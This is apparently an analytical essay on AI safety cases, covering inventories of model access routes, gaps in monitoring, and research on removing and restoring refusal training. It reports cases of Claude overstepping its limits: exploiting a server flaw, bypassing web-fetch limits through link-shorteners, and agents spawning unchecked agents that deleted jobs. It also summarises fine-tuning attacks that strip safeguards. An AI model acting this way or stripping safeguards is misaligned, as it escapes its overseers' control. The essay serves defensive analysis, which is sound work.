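In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and accessing data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the July incidents, with minimal real-world effect. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anyone documenting that configuration would have listed those limits as a restriction, which would have matched the settings but misstated what the model could reach.

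### Models and agents inside the company

Customers cannot use Model 2, the most capable model in Anthropic's August report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company had no plans to release it. Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release, but the company did a shorter review before wide internal use and at first limited the model to places with better controls.

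If the least-restricted configuration means the one with the fewest safeguards, counting internal use, it is probably one that the developer's own employees use rather than a customer tier. A developer could argue that its employees are few, known and accountable. This is a fair argument about misuse by people, but a less convincing one about agents that act for those employees and have access to sensitive systems.

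One episode in the August report shows how such a configuration can arise without anyone choosing it. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Neither the logs nor the offline monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. The agent followed outdated instructions and started more agents with their permission checks turned off, which the monitoring also missed. Anthropic found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. It thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

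Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. When the report came out, the monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. At the end of August, the company said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

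Even where the monitoring applied, it often covered very little of the traffic. Anthropic checked every completion with extended thinking from its most common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involved tools. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the August report's higher misalignment rating all happened in the traffic checked at 0.2%. If the monitor samples each exchange independently, it would have an even chance of sampling any part of an incident only after about 350 exchanges. An author who writes "we monitor internal use" should therefore state the sampling rate for each configuration.

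### What an inventory has to record

A list of models or products would have missed most of these cases. A useful inventory has one entry for every way a person or program can get output from the weights, including ways that only staff, contractors and testers use.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact model or snapshot | The contractors' route gave access to Mythos Preview for only part of the time it was open |
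| Who can use it, and who vetted them | Vendors had screened the 50,000 feedback workers |
| Which safeguards run, and when someone last tested them | The biological classifiers were off for eleven months |
| Where flags and logs go | One setting turned off both the blocking and the record of it |
| Tools and network access, as tested | Claude had an internet connection that the testers thought was closed |
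| Which further agents it can start, with what permissions | Agents started other agents that skipped permission checks |
| An owner and an expiry date | Nobody had updated the old instructions on the cluster |

The entries about testing matter most. Anthropic's policy required biological classifiers, so its documents presumably showed the feedback platforms serving models with them. An inventory compiled from policies and design documents would have contained the same mistake.

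The author can group routes that have the same users and safeguards, then argue about each group once. Several hundred routes might fall into a dozen groups. But the author should list every route before grouping them, because starting from the groups would leave out any route that fits none of them.

### Arguing that nothing is missing

No search can prove that an inventory is complete. A developer can still make omissions harder and limit the damage they do.

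One check comes from bookkeeping. Write T for all the traffic that the developer's servers handled in a month and tₖ for the part that came through listed configuration k. The unexplained traffic is then

U = T − Σ tₖ.

If U is above zero, somebody is using a configuration that isn't on the list. This check would catch a forgotten product or an unregistered key, but it would have missed the feedback platforms, because their traffic carried a valid internal label and would have been counted under "internal use". If anyone had set an expected figure for that entry, the platforms' 12 million exchanges a month might have looked surprisingly high.

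Test requests would have worked better. Each week, the developer sends every configuration a harmless request designed to trigger the classifier, and investigates any configuration that produces no block or log entry. On the feedback platforms, this would have exposed the problem within days. An empty classifier log can also be a warning sign. Sonnet 5 later flagged an average of more than 100 high-risk transcripts a month from those platforms, so a working log should probably have contained some entries.

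Two teams could also search separately, one from the code that controls access and one from the traffic logs. Ecologists use the overlap between two samples of animals to estimate how many they have missed, and the same sum works here. If one team finds n₁ configurations, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

If one team lists 40 configurations and another lists 30, with 24 on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that what hides a configuration from one team doesn't also hide it from the other. A flag that turns off logging breaks this assumption by hiding configurations from both teams, and the true total would then be higher.

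A better approach is to make the safety case depend less on the inventory of configurations. A developer can build its servers to apply the strictest safeguards to every request that lacks a specific, signed exemption with an owner and an end date. An overlooked configuration then gets the same safeguards as the public tier. The safety case has to show only that the list of exemptions is complete, and the servers can generate that list. Anthropic's feedback traffic also had an exemption, but it covered anything marked internal. Under a stricter design, someone would have had to sign an exemption for 50,000 contractors by name or by vendor, and would probably have questioned why they needed it.

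Outsiders can check such claims only if they see more than the developer's own write-up. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed that section for METR solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak reasoning in it, but they can't discover a platform it leaves out. They call their review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing. Anthropic has since announced deeper access for its evaluators, and METR expects to work on different terms in future. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

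Anthropic also tried using a model as a reviewer. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misalignment section omitted or misrepresented what the company knew. In 24 minutes the model produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that the company had fully redacted an incident that the model rated among the most informative. This kind of review is a quick way to compare an inventory with the code that runs. But the reviewer was a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models, a limitation it included in its output, and it could find only what somebody had written down.

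The scope of a search also has to be public. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found the three July incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. In his letter of 2 September, Casar complained that the company hadn't specified which models, dates and types of evaluation those runs covered, or said whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a week later Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models reached the open internet. One outside partner had built all four. The second search was more than 3,000 times as large as the first, so it much more strongly supports a claim that little remains to be found. But it could only cover transcripts that exist, and the unmonitored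 agents on the cluster left no monitoring record.

OpenAI had warning signs that it didn't act on. According to Casar, the company has acknowledged that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody passed on why this mattered. OpenAI later let outside researchers examine information about the Hugging Face attack. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, points out that this was voluntary and that no rule required OpenAI to publish as much as it did. An inventory needs someone with the authority to act when a configuration behaves unexpectedly, since the people who notice may not know what it means.

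Signed exemptions and weekly test requests work only on servers that the developer runs. They don't cover a copy of Claude Gov on a classified network, or a testing firm's environment where the API works as intended but the network around it is open. For those configurations, the developer has to rely on an inspection by whoever runs the site, and the safety case should name that organisation and give the date of its last inspection.

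## How lastingly safeguards can be removed and restored

Classifiers, monitoring, account checks and system prompts are separate from the model's weights, so a developer can switch them off for one customer and on again without changing the model. A developer can revoke a signed exemption from the classifiers in seconds, and the customer's next request goes through them again. Refusal training, by contrast, changes the weights. Removing its effects takes further training, and restoring them takes more, which produces a third set of weights rather than the original.

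How a safeguard is restored affects how far a safety case can rely on old test results. If Anthropic moves a customer from Mythos 5.2 back to Fable 5.2, the customer uses the same configuration as the general public, and the red-team results for that configuration apply. If a developer instead retrains a permissive model to refuse, the result is a new model that no red team has attacked.

### How little it takes to undo refusal training

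By 2024, researchers had shown that training a chat model on a few harmful examples, or sometimes on harmless ones, could remove its refusals. Newer work measures how few examples are needed and how much capability the model loses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, fine-tuned four open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on unsafe questions and answers from 13 categories. Training on 13 examples, one per category, made three of the models much less safe. The fourth, Gemma 2, resisted most of the six training methods they tried, but one worked on it too. The models averaged 74.7 on four tests of general ability before training and between 68.5 and 75.7 afterwards, depending on the method, so an attacker who chose the method well would lose almost none of the model's general ability.

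Training on harmless examples can also remove safeguards. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that gave no unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful requests. After training on 100 ordinary instructions, which needed only one data-centre GPU, the models gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 86% of the requests. The effect on general knowledge varied a lot. One Llama version fell from 66% to 52% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while the matching Qwen version fell from 74% to 71%.

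Their explanation is that a model still recognises a harmful request after this training, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they copied the final layer's activity from the original Llama model into the damaged one at the start of an answer, which recovered 97% of the original model's leaning towards refusal.

A deliberate attacker can keep the capability loss small. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 automated trials for each pairing. It counted only results that cost the model at most 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests. Without the limit on lost capability, the search could produce a compliant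 model that was of little use. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test.

Software ran the search, so the attacker's skill matters less than it used to. Larger size doesn't seem to protect a model. In early tests with 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93.

None of these models is close to Mythos or Astra, but closed models can lose their refusals too. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's refusals by fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples, and the model stayed about as useful. OpenAI later did much the same to gpt-oss in its worst-case study. The main obstacle to doing this with stolen frontier weights is probably hardware. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, whereas Anthropic's weights take up several terabytes, and a thief would need enough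 machines to hold and train them. But a group able to steal such weights could probably get the machines too, so a safety case author shouldn't count refusal training as protection against theft.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to strip a safeguard from weights that an attacker can modify. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, and presented it as the first method to withstand rigorous red-teaming. Qi and colleagues soon re-tested it, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that both their work and a later study found that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning attacks and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

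The 2026 results are not much better. Hossain and colleagues found that a published TAR version of Llama 3 8B had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with the undefended model's 0.45. They also applied each of seven defences to three models, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

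A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that papers on defences against tampering often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (single updates to the weights), while independent red teams estimate that the best defences resist several hundred. A safety case that relies on tamper resistance should therefore use an independent test.

Some defences helped against a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, one defence with carefully chosen settings cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. With the same defence, the score on Llama 3 8B was still 0.41. A company that trains models on its customers' behalf can impose such limits, but a thief has no reason to accept them.

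### When customers fine-tune a hosted model

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model and runs it on its own servers, so the customer never holds the weights. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that the developer implicitly assumes the model's refusals will survive the customer's training.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested that assumption on OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini and on open models. GPT-4o-mini refused more often than the open models. But after training on a common set of instructions, some of its answers were threatening or sexually abusive, unlike the original model's. A developer that checked only the refusal rate would miss this. Models with near-identical training also differed in how harmful they were, so a test of one customer's model is weak evidence about another's.

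Providers can inspect each job. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads the customer's data and then questions the finished model. It catches half of the malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch 50 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. An attacker who submitted four jobs from separate accounts would get at least one through with probability

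1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%,

assuming that the agent's misses are independent.

A provider can also change the training itself. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes rewarding refusals while a customer fine-tunes a code-writing model. This works only if the provider controls the training, so it does not help if the weights are stolen.

If a hosted model loses its refusals, the provider can still protect it by running classifiers on the traffic. The provider should retest the classifiers on the new version, as it should after any change to the weights.

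OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. The service no longer accepts new users, and OpenAI plans to stop accepting new training jobs on 6 January 2027. But OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says that existing fine-tuned models will stay available until the company retires their base models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February post on a Microsoft blog, said that existing customers could continue to fine-tune both models on Azure. A safety case therefore has to cover customers' fine-tuned models for some time after OpenAI's service closes.

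### Never teaching the dangerous knowledge

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it, so O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping that knowledge out of the training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that used terms connected with dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the last phase of training, a milder filter used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

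The test questions covered biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The study therefore used harder versions, including one in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general ability.

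The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing science by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of it for about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

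W(b) is the most harmful thing an attacker could do with the model after spending a budget b on altering its weights. Refusal training barely lowers W(b), because an attacker can remove the refusals with a small b. Filtering lowers W(b) over a larger range of b, but only for the filtered subject.

The known weakness of filtered models is that they can still use the missing information if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers reply that an attacker who can find the text could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is fair when one page contains the answer, but less convincing when a model can read fifty papers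 and work out a plan from them.

The experiment is also small by current standards. A frontier model might work out the missing facts from the biology it knows, and no one has published a test of this. By 2025, several leading developers had said they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Filtering also looks harder to apply to cybersecurity, since finding a flaw in a program uses much of the same knowledge as writing the program.

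O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this weakness to give only trusted users access to dangerous biology. The developer would keep the information out of the weights and put it in a database that the model can search only for those users. Disconnecting the database would immediately remove the model's access to the information, and a thief who took only the weights would not get it. The developer would still need to test the model with the database attached, since trusted customers would use that version.

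Removing knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, is much less reliable. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that existing methods often leave the knowledge in place, and retraining brings it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on harmless data can also bring it back. Sentences about different people or things revived the forgotten material when they shared its structure, while sentences on the same topic in another format did not. A provider that screens customers' uploads for dangerous topics would let the structurally similar sentences through.

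### Teaching a permissive model to refuse again

A developer that has kept the original weights can serve them again, which restores the refusals exactly. Retraining makes sense only if the developer wants to keep something the permissive model has gained. OpenAI might, for example, want to offer some of GPT-6 Cyber's skills to the public. A company that adopts another developer's altered model may not have the original weights to return to.

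Refusals are easy to restore. Guo, Chen and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to reduce unsafe answers to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 after training on 5,000 examples. Starting the answer with an apology cut unsafe answers in one Llama version from 86% to 35% without any training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also reports restoring damaged models to about their original level of safety. However, these results only describe behaviour on tests, and in their main experiments Guo, Chen and colleagues didn't attack the model again after restoring its refusals.

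Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to a proper test in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. They trained models on a mixture of a useful skill and 1,500 harmful examples, repaired the models with five methods, and then changed the prompt format. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to the following shares of 700 harmful requests:

| Model | Format used for the repair | Minimal format |
|---|---|---|
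| Never attacked | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Repaired with their own method | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Repaired with four other methods | 3.1% to 30.9% | 22.3% to 42.3% |

They conclude that every repair depends on the prompt, and that a model can pass its acceptance test and still fail when a user rewrites the system prompt. But the model that nobody had attacked was also weak under the minimal format. Their best repaired model was roughly as robust on this test, coming within about eight requests of it, a difference that could be chance. The other repaired models were worse. The best repair uses the original model as a teacher, so someone who has only the altered copy can't use it.

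Two models can also get the same score and differ in how easily they relapse. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why. Take a model partway through an answer, and write p for the chance that the finished answer will be safe. Let aᵢ be the chance that the next token is i if the answer turns out safe, bᵢ the same if it turns out unsafe, and tᵢ the share of the training data in which token i comes next. In a simplified case, a little training changes the model's safety in proportion to

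p(1 − p) × [−p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ² + Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) tᵢ].

The first two terms in the brackets pull the model away from its current behaviour, so a mostly safe model is pulled towards unsafe answers. This pull is stronger when the safe answers are all alike. Σ aᵢ² is 1 with one stock opening and 0.1 with ten equally likely openings. In the experiments, models trained on stock refusals lost their safety faster than models trained on varied ones, which is consistent with this.

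The last term, the pull of the new training data, depends on a and b as well as on the data, so two models with the same p can respond to the same examples at different speeds. Huang, Chen and Dong trained models towards a behaviour, trained them back until their scores roughly matched the starting point, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the behaviour returned. When narrow training had made models broadly harmful and benign training had repaired them, a few steps of malicious fine-tuning brought the harmful behaviour back. Huang and colleagues advise against auditing a model by its behaviour alone.

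The same effect can help a defender, because earlier safety training also leaves a trace. This may be why ten examples were enough to restore it. A quick relapse under fine-tuning matters only if an attacker can train the model, so it is a small concern for a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune and a serious one for weights that somebody might steal.

Repeatedly removing and restoring a model's safeguards seems to degrade it. Zhang and colleagues did this to Llama 3.1 five times. After each repair, the model was somewhat less safe than after the previous one. It also became somewhat harder to corrupt and slightly less capable. They also found that safety training could make Gemma 2 less safe when the earlier attack on it had failed, so repairing a model as a precaution can do harm.

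All of this evidence comes from models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. Nobody appears to have removed and restored a frontier model's refusals, then had the same red team test that model and an untouched copy. A developer that already makes helpful-only variants could do this with fairly little extra work.

### After a customer loses access

Closing a trusted account restores the safeguards on that customer's future requests, but the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced. A saved exploit still works until somebody patches the flaw it targets, and no patch exists for a laboratory protocol or a model distilled from saved transcripts. Anthropic quickly cut off the contractors who had gained access to Mythos Preview, but that could not take back anything they had saved.

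The remaining risk is

C(public tier with saved outputs) − C(public tier alone),

where C is again the most harmful thing a determined user could get done. Nobody seems to have measured it. A developer could give one team a month of trusted access, withdraw it, and set the team new tasks on the public tier with its saved files to hand. A second team of similar skill would attempt the same tasks without the files. If the first team did much better, the safety case should count former customers as well as current ones.

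Some of the risk would fade as software changes and public models improve. Until then, an author can argue that withdrawing access stops the harm from growing, which is weaker than claiming that it restores the earlier level of safety.

### When evidence carries over

Fable and Mythos share weights, so evidence about the bare model applies to both, but classifier results apply only where the same classifiers run. For example, Fable's biology results could support the safety case for a cyber customer using Mythos, as long as the biology safeguards and the monitoring behind them are the same.

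Further training breaks most of these links, including in subjects that the training didn't touch. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code, and found that this had eroded its safety training in other areas. GPT-6 Cyber's training had a different aim, and OpenAI also trained it to respect a researcher's limits, so it may well have kept its other refusals. But tests of GPT-6 Astra can't establish that, so OpenAI would have to test the cyber model's refusals on biology too, even though customers don't buy it for that purpose.

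| How the developer makes the tier | What carries over | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, with outside safeguards switched off | Capability and behaviour of the bare model | Everything that relied on those safeguards |
| The same safeguards switched on again | Earlier attack results, if the safeguards are unchanged | Whether they run on this customer's traffic, and what the customer kept |
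| Further training by the developer | Little beyond a rough guide to capability | Capability and refusals, in every dangerous field |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | Results on outside classifiers, once the developer has checked that they still work | Each customer's model |
| A permissive model retrained to refuse | Capability, approximately | Refusals under varied prompts, and under brief fine-tuning if attackers could train it |
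| Filtered training data, with a database for trusted users | Evidence that the weights lack the knowledge | The model with the database attached |

Copies outside the developer's control need a separate rule. Evidence that a hosted model refuses shouldn't count for a stolen or published copy, since retraining on a few dozen examples may be enough to remove the refusals. Evidence that the model never learned something can count, but only against attackers who retrain the model no more than testers have and can't supply the missing information themselves.
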